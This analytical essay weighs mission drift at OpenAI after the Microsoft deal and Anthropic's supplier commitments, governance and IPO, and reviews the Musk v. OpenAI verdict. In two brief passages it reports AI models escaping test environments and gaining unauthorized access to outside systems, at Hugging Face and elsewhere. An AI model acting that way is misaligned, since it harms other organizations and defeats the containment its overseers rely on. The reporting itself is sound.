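Anthropic must make minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the computing capacity, but the money is due only as they deliver that capacity. AIStockWire notes that Anthropic can end a contract if the supplier seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach.

Anthropic keeps adding commitments. An amended filing in early November put the total at $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). AIStockWire's total is lower, at $671.5 billion, probably because it leaves out some leases. On either count, no supplier in the table accounts for more than about a fifth of the total.

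The suppliers also have much less formal say than Microsoft had at OpenAI in 2019. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) quotes Amazon's accounts, which describe its holding as "nonvoting preferred stock." Amazon has also agreed not to own more than 12% of Anthropic. The founders control Anthropic through a special class of shares, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust would take over once enough founders had left. No supplier is known to have the kind of right to block mergers that Amodei fought at OpenAI.

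Amodei and his colleagues had presumably learned from that dispute, but they also had more bargaining power. In 2019 Microsoft was the only company known to be offering OpenAI a billion dollars, whereas three of the world's largest cloud companies have wanted Anthropic's business.

Google's revenue targets resemble the one Murati recorded, a $100 million target tied to an investment of up to $10 billion. Google can tie $30 billion to its own targets. Anthropic has blacked out the figures in the public version of the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would meet the targets easily or would have to sell much harder. A supplier that can withhold this much money has some influence over a lab's priorities, even without any votes.

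### Do several suppliers reduce dependence?

A lab that buys compute from several suppliers gives each one less leverage over it. If five companies each provide 20% of a lab's compute and one demands that it release a model early, the lab can refuse and lose at most a fifth of its compute. A lab with a single supplier could lose all its compute. Anthropic has spent years building software that moves work among different clouds and types of chip, so its willingness to leave any one provider is more credible.

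The protection is weaker when computing is scarce, because the other four companies may have none to spare. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 29% of its revenue, and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. It could evidently get more computing quickly, but at a price a smaller lab could not have paid.

Some of the suppliers also depend on the same companies. Microsoft and SpaceX both use Nvidia's chips, and Broadcom helps Google make the chips it designs for AI. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, whoever designs them. If an earthquake or a war stopped its factories, having contracts with five companies would not help Anthropic much.

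Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing and also compete with it. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" or learn about its plans. SpaceX, another supplier, belongs to Musk and has its own AI subsidiary. The three cloud companies are also important to Anthropic's sales, since cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. If one of them became hostile, Anthropic could lose computing and customers at the same time.

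Anthropic is trying to bypass cloud providers by leasing data centers more directly, and it expects to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. This should reduce its dependence on companies that sell competing models, but it also creates new obligations to landlords and lenders. Anthropic adds the 9% interest on Broadcom's credit to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash. If Anthropic drew all $42 billion at once and repaid it after five years, it would owe about $65.5 billion.

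So Anthropic is less exposed to any one supplier than OpenAI was in 2020, but has promised far more money in total. If it ever wanted to stop selling a dangerous model, no supplier could outvote the founders to prevent it, but Anthropic would still have to pay its suppliers. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion before the share offering, which raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If its $895.4 billion of commitments fell evenly over ten years and it could cancel none of them, it could pay for a little over two years with no revenue. It could cancel some and would keep selling its safer models, so it could probably afford a pause of a year or two, but a much longer one would need its suppliers' cooperation.

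## Mission drift

Researchers use the term "mission drift" mostly for organizations that mix charity with business. *In Search of the Hybrid Ideal*, by Battilana, Lee and colleagues, defines it as "a focus on profits to the detriment of the social good". *Governance in integrated hybrid organizations*, by Wolf and Mair (2019), describes it as losing sight of a social mission under market and political pressure.

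The usual example of mission drift is microfinance, or small loans to people whom banks consider too poor to lend to. A large loan costs about as much to administer as a small one and earns more interest, so a lender that needs revenue has a reason to make slightly larger loans every year. After ten years, most of its borrowers might be shop owners, even though nobody decided to stop serving the poor.

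*Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) defines mission drift as a gap that outsiders perceive between an organization's actions and its image. This definition works for studying reputations, but it would mean that OpenAI drifted as soon as enough people thought so, and the headlines about the GPT-3 license would be enough to establish it. A factual definition is more useful for judging OpenAI. On that definition, an organization drifts when its conduct gradually moves away from its stated purpose.

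Gradualness is an important part of mission drift. In *Anchors Aweigh?*, Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) object that Grimes and colleagues confuse drift with deliberate strategic change. They point out that earlier researchers saw drift as slow and unintended, and often noticed it only in retrospect.

The microfinance lender could also change in ways that people easily confuse with drift:

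- It changes its means if it replaces its loan officers with a phone app and goes on lending to the same people.
- It openly changes its mission if it announces that it will now lend to small businesses.
- It breaks a promise if it told donors it would never charge more than 20% interest and then charges 25%, even if the extra revenue lets it reach more poor people.

A change in means can still start mission drift. *Safeguarding Purpose Integrity in Social Enterprises* criticizes earlier research for assuming that means are morally neutral. A lab that has to please investors will probably choose different projects from one that doesn't, even if both have the same mission statement.

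The charge that the Microsoft deal made OpenAI drift, and did damage by doing so, depends on four claims:

1. OpenAI had a definite mission.
2. Its conduct moved away from that mission.
3. The Microsoft deal caused the move.
4. The move made the mission less likely to succeed.

### How definite the mission was

OpenAI's stated purpose was that AGI should benefit all of humanity. It did not have to build AGI itself. As Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* points out, OpenAI wrote in its charter that it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". But it's hard to say what conduct would violate this purpose. A microfinance lender can count its poor borrowers, while OpenAI has no comparable number, and almost any AI company can argue that its products benefit people.

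The promise to be a nonprofit was much more definite, and some recruits took pay cuts because of it. It is less clear whether being a nonprofit was part of the mission or only a means to it. In an email that OpenAI published, Musk told Altman on November 20, 2015, three weeks before the launch, that it was probably "better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". (A C corp is an ordinary American company.) OpenAI also says that Musk accepted in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit structure.

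OpenAI chose which emails to publish, but Musk's words are clear, and they make it hard for him to argue that the nonprofit structure was non-negotiable from the start. They are a weaker answer to other critics, such as a programmer who took a pay cut to join in 2016 after reading the launch statement, without having seen Musk's email.

OpenAI's mission specified who should benefit but little else. The commitments in the charter make it more specific. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI limited conflicts of interest or kept itself free to help a rival, even if they can't check whether it is benefiting humanity.

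### What changed at OpenAI

The earliest outside account of a change comes from Kevin Scott of Microsoft. GeekWire reports that in March 2018 he asked colleagues whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its plans for a commercial arm, and added that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

Scott had no lawsuit in mind and no stake in OpenAI yet, so this is good evidence that the plan looked like a departure to a well-informed observer. But it isn't evidence that OpenAI deceived anyone, because Scott was guessing at what donors believed and was irritated with OpenAI at the time. Reid Hoffman, the donor Scott says he was thinking of, also later backed the new company.

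Holden Karnofsky, a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, objected that the capped-profit structure severely undervalued the nonprofit. "I can't do that in good faith," he said, according to the New Yorker article by Farrow and Marantz that thezvi quotes.

Karnofsky's vote on the structure is disputed. According to notes from the time, he voted against it. A lawyer for the board then said a dissent "might be a flag to investigate further", and the minutes list him as abstaining, apparently without his consent. OpenAI told the magazine that several employees remember him abstaining, and supplied the minutes.

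The minutes can't settle this, because the accusation is that they are false. The employees' memories are separate evidence, but they are about seven years old. Notes made at the time would normally be better evidence, but how much better depends on who wrote them. Skeptics have a reason to discount Karnofsky's side, because he is married to Daniela Amodei. But the Amodeis were still working at OpenAI and had no rival company to promote.

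If someone did alter his vote, that was serious misconduct, but it is weak evidence about mission drift. His objection is better evidence, and it was about the price, which a director could dispute while fully accepting that OpenAI needed investors.

The price became a much bigger issue in the restructuring that OpenAI completed on October 28, 2025. OpenAI turned the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, with no caps on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it. To see what it gave up, suppose that the old caps came to exactly $250 billion in total and that investors and employees had to receive all of it before the nonprofit got anything:

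| Total paid out to owners | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Nonprofit's share at 26% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $300 billion | $50 billion | $78 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.75 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The two arrangements pay the nonprofit the same amount at about $338 billion. The true break-even figure is probably much higher, because later investments came with their own caps. If the caps totaled $1 trillion, it would be about $1.35 trillion. Either way, the nonprofit does better without the caps if OpenAI is merely a successful company, but far worse if it builds AGI and earns trillions, which is the outcome OpenAI designed the caps for.

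The loss is hard to estimate because it depends on how likely those enormous profits are. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, thezvi puts it at more than $250 billion, perhaps more than $500 billion. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring, the Foundation's remaining stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, which is a lot of money for a charity but a smaller claim on the future OpenAI says it is working toward.

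The nonprofit kept more power than its 26% stake suggests. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in a May 2025 letter that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the company. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* explains that the nonprofit holds special shares that let its board appoint and dismiss the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before allowing the restructuring. The most important is that directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, when making safety and security decisions.

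*The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) identifies the board as the body that has to keep a hybrid organization from drifting. OpenAI's board had trouble doing this even when it had greater formal powers. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. Toner testified that OpenAI's processes for decisions with a "material impact on the mission were inadequate". Altman replied that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology, and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. Even if he is right about the discussions, directors who didn't know about the release could hardly supervise it.

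The board's safety committee seems to have done better since. Zico Kolter, who chairs it, testified at Musk's trial that the committee had twice formally asked to delay models and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain reports this testimony even though it helps OpenAI's case. The group also notes that Kolter is the only director of the nonprofit who does not sit on the company's board, and that it has found no public sign of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

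The committee's work became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27, OpenAI's responders had connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". This was a serious misjudgment. OpenAI may have been moving too fast, but nobody has shown that commercial pressure caused the misjudgment, or what the committee knew at the time.

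How OpenAI used its computing power is more direct evidence of its priorities. In 2023 it publicly promised 20% of the compute it had secured to date to a new team working on keeping very powerful AI under control. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it got 1% to 2%. Researchers believed OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When the team's leader, Jan Leike, complained, Mira Murati told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

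If those four people are right, OpenAI broke a promise. Whether it also drifted from its mission depends on what share of its compute went to safety in an earlier year such as 2018, and there is no published figure for that.

The claim that OpenAI moved away from its mission is well supported on money and openness. It is less clear on control, because the nonprofit kept real powers and may or may not be using them. Much of the change was deliberate. OpenAI announced the capped-profit company in 2019 and negotiated the 2025 restructuring with two states in public view, which looks more like strategic change than drift in the strict sense. But nobody at OpenAI announced in 2019 that the caps would be gone in six years, and a series of deliberate steps can still lead to a result the organization never chose.

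### Whether Microsoft caused it

The change began before the Microsoft deal. Musk and the other founders were discussing a for-profit structure in 2017, Scott wrote his email 16 months before Microsoft invested, and OpenAI announced the capped-profit company four months before the investment.

The deal probably made the change faster and harder to reverse. OpenAI's staff came to treat a revenue target as a condition of Microsoft's next investment, and Microsoft's merger veto made it harder to keep one of the charter's main promises. Farrow and Marantz also report that Microsoft launched an early ChatGPT in India before finishing a mandatory safety review. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the review was "kind of completely ignored". McCauley heard about the release from an employee after a board meeting. Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings.

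This is the best evidence that the partnership affected safety as well as money. Microsoft could skip the review because the partnership gave it its own access to the model. But this is only one incident, and Altman was responsible for his own silence about it.

Grimes and colleagues argue that organizations with little freedom over their resources tend to change the core of what they do, because they start serving whoever pays. That fits OpenAI after 2019. But they also expect organizations with plenty of spare money to stray, since their members can pursue pet projects. If OpenAI had received $10 billion in donations instead, it might still have drifted from its mission, perhaps toward whatever its researchers found most exciting.

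The December 2020 departures may themselves have been a cause of mission drift. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues point to research suggesting that an organization with several goals needs people who care about each of them, because each group stops the others from taking over. If so, OpenAI lost one of these checks when seven senior people who cared about safety resigned together. Their departure probably made OpenAI less serious about safety. The Microsoft deal contributed to this only insofar as it contributed to the resignations.

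Microsoft seems to have sped up a change that was already under way. Another large investor would probably have had much the same effect, though it might not also have wanted to sell OpenAI's models.

### Whether it hurt the mission

OpenAI's best defense is that a lab without computing power could not have influenced AGI. Its lawyers argued at Musk's trial that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). OpenAI had also warned in its charter that it would need substantial resources, so raising a lot of money did not in itself depart from the charter. But the need for money doesn't excuse every term, such as the merger veto.

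Microfinance lenders made a similar defense. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work in the field, accused several of them of mission drift when they pursued profits. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues write that such criticism receded once lenders argued that they needed outside capital to reach enough poor people. But each loan was useful, and a bigger lender could make more of them. It's less obvious that a bigger AI lab does more good, because its size also affects what other labs do.

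Some invented odds show why this matters. Suppose that OpenAI would handle AGI better than its rivals, but less well with a commercial investor than without one:

| | OpenAI builds AGI first | Good outcome if OpenAI is first | Good outcome if a rival is first | Good outcome overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No large investor | 2% | 90% | 50% | 51% |
| Large investor, rivals unaffected | 30% | 60% | 50% | 53% |
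| Large investor, rivals rush | 30% | 60% | 40% | 46% |

Taking the money helps slightly if rivals would have behaved the same way regardless, even though OpenAI itself becomes less careful, but it hurts if OpenAI's success makes rivals rush and cut corners. The defense about compute addresses only OpenAI's chance of being first. The argument depends on how much OpenAI sped up other companies, and GPT-3 and ChatGPT gave them a reason to hurry.

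Even if someone else would soon have given them the same reason, a delay of a year or two might have helped people working on safety. OpenAI had said it would count helping others as success, so it never strictly needed to be first.

The claim that the change made the mission less likely to succeed is therefore the weakest of the four. It could easily be true, but it depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had not become rich.

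### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit was the best chance for a court ruling on some of this, but it produced none. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024. He claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust (a legal duty to use gifts for their intended purpose) and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach. He wanted up to $134 billion, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

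OpenAI's lawyers argued that the gifts were unconditional, and that Musk himself had proposed a for-profit company as long as he controlled it. The testimony on the 2019 deal was mostly about whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Microsoft argued that it had made a risky investment and did not run OpenAI, while Musk's lawyers relied on Microsoft's approval rights and its share of the capital. Much of the remaining testimony was about Altman's honesty. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Musk's lawyer asked him, "Are you completely trustworthy?" and Altman replied, "I believe so."

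On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the time limit was three years. The American Bazaar gives the cut-off dates for the three counts as August 5, 2021, August 5, 2022, and November 14, 2021.

Microsoft's first investment, the GPT-3 license, and Musk's September 2020 tweet that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI all came before those dates. The tweet makes it hard to believe that Musk noticed the problem only later.

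The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested his appeal would be difficult, because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury on the facts.

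Musk is right that nobody decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* describes the defendants as "not liable", which is correct but easy to misread. They won because Musk sued too late, not because the jurors found that OpenAI had kept to its mission. The jurors also didn't need to consider whether Microsoft had aided a breach, and they didn't reach OpenAI's defense that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its employees for a rival AI business.

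Musk is wrong to suggest that this makes the answer obvious. He said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", but the jury did not find that either.

Even a full ruling would have only partly settled whether OpenAI had drifted from its mission, because breach of trust and mission drift are different. The jury could have cleared OpenAI because Musk's gifts came without conditions, even if OpenAI had drifted far from its mission. It could also have found OpenAI liable for misusing his gifts, even if going commercial had made a good outcome from AGI more likely.

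### The same test for Anthropic

Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI partly because of how it was changing, so it is fair to ask the same questions about Anthropic, the company they founded. As Hao writes in *Empire of AI*, Anthropic embraced its reputation as the principled lab that put safety first.

Anthropic's founding purpose was as vague as OpenAI's, but the company was more open about commerce, since it planned from the start to deploy its systems. Amodei had expected to build AGI with about 50 people and $10 billion. His ideal mix was three-quarters public good and one-quarter market.

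Anthropic's conduct has moved far from that picture. Judging by its filings, it took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than Amodei had expected AGI to cost. Its computing commitments are about 90 times his estimate, and it has sold shares to the public.

Most of this is a change in methods. The 50 people and the $10 billion were forecasts, and Amodei got them wrong. His ratio of three to one is closer to a statement of purpose, and it's hard to believe selling things is only a quarter of what Anthropic does today. But the ratio comes from a memo he wrote before leaving OpenAI, and he did not present it as a public promise.

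The founders wanted scale from the beginning and soon had to compete with ChatGPT, so no single deal explains the growth. The suppliers came later, and the revenue targets that Google can set may now also encourage growth.

Anthropic has a better answer than OpenAI to the charge of breaking promises. Anthropic was a for-profit company from the start, so it didn't collect donations as a charity or persuade programmers to take lower pay at a nonprofit.

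Anthropic's defense on the mission is nearly the same as OpenAI's. Amodei has said that if his approach worked, other companies would copy it, and they are much more likely to copy a large competitor than a lab of 50 people. The defense also has the same weakness, since a large competitor gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Anthropic is known for safety, but Not For Private Gain notes that the company's models have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, after someone accidentally left them running outside a sealed test environment. The paper considers OpenAI's incident more serious. Amodei's argument would be much stronger with evidence that a rival had adopted an expensive safety practice because Anthropic did it first.
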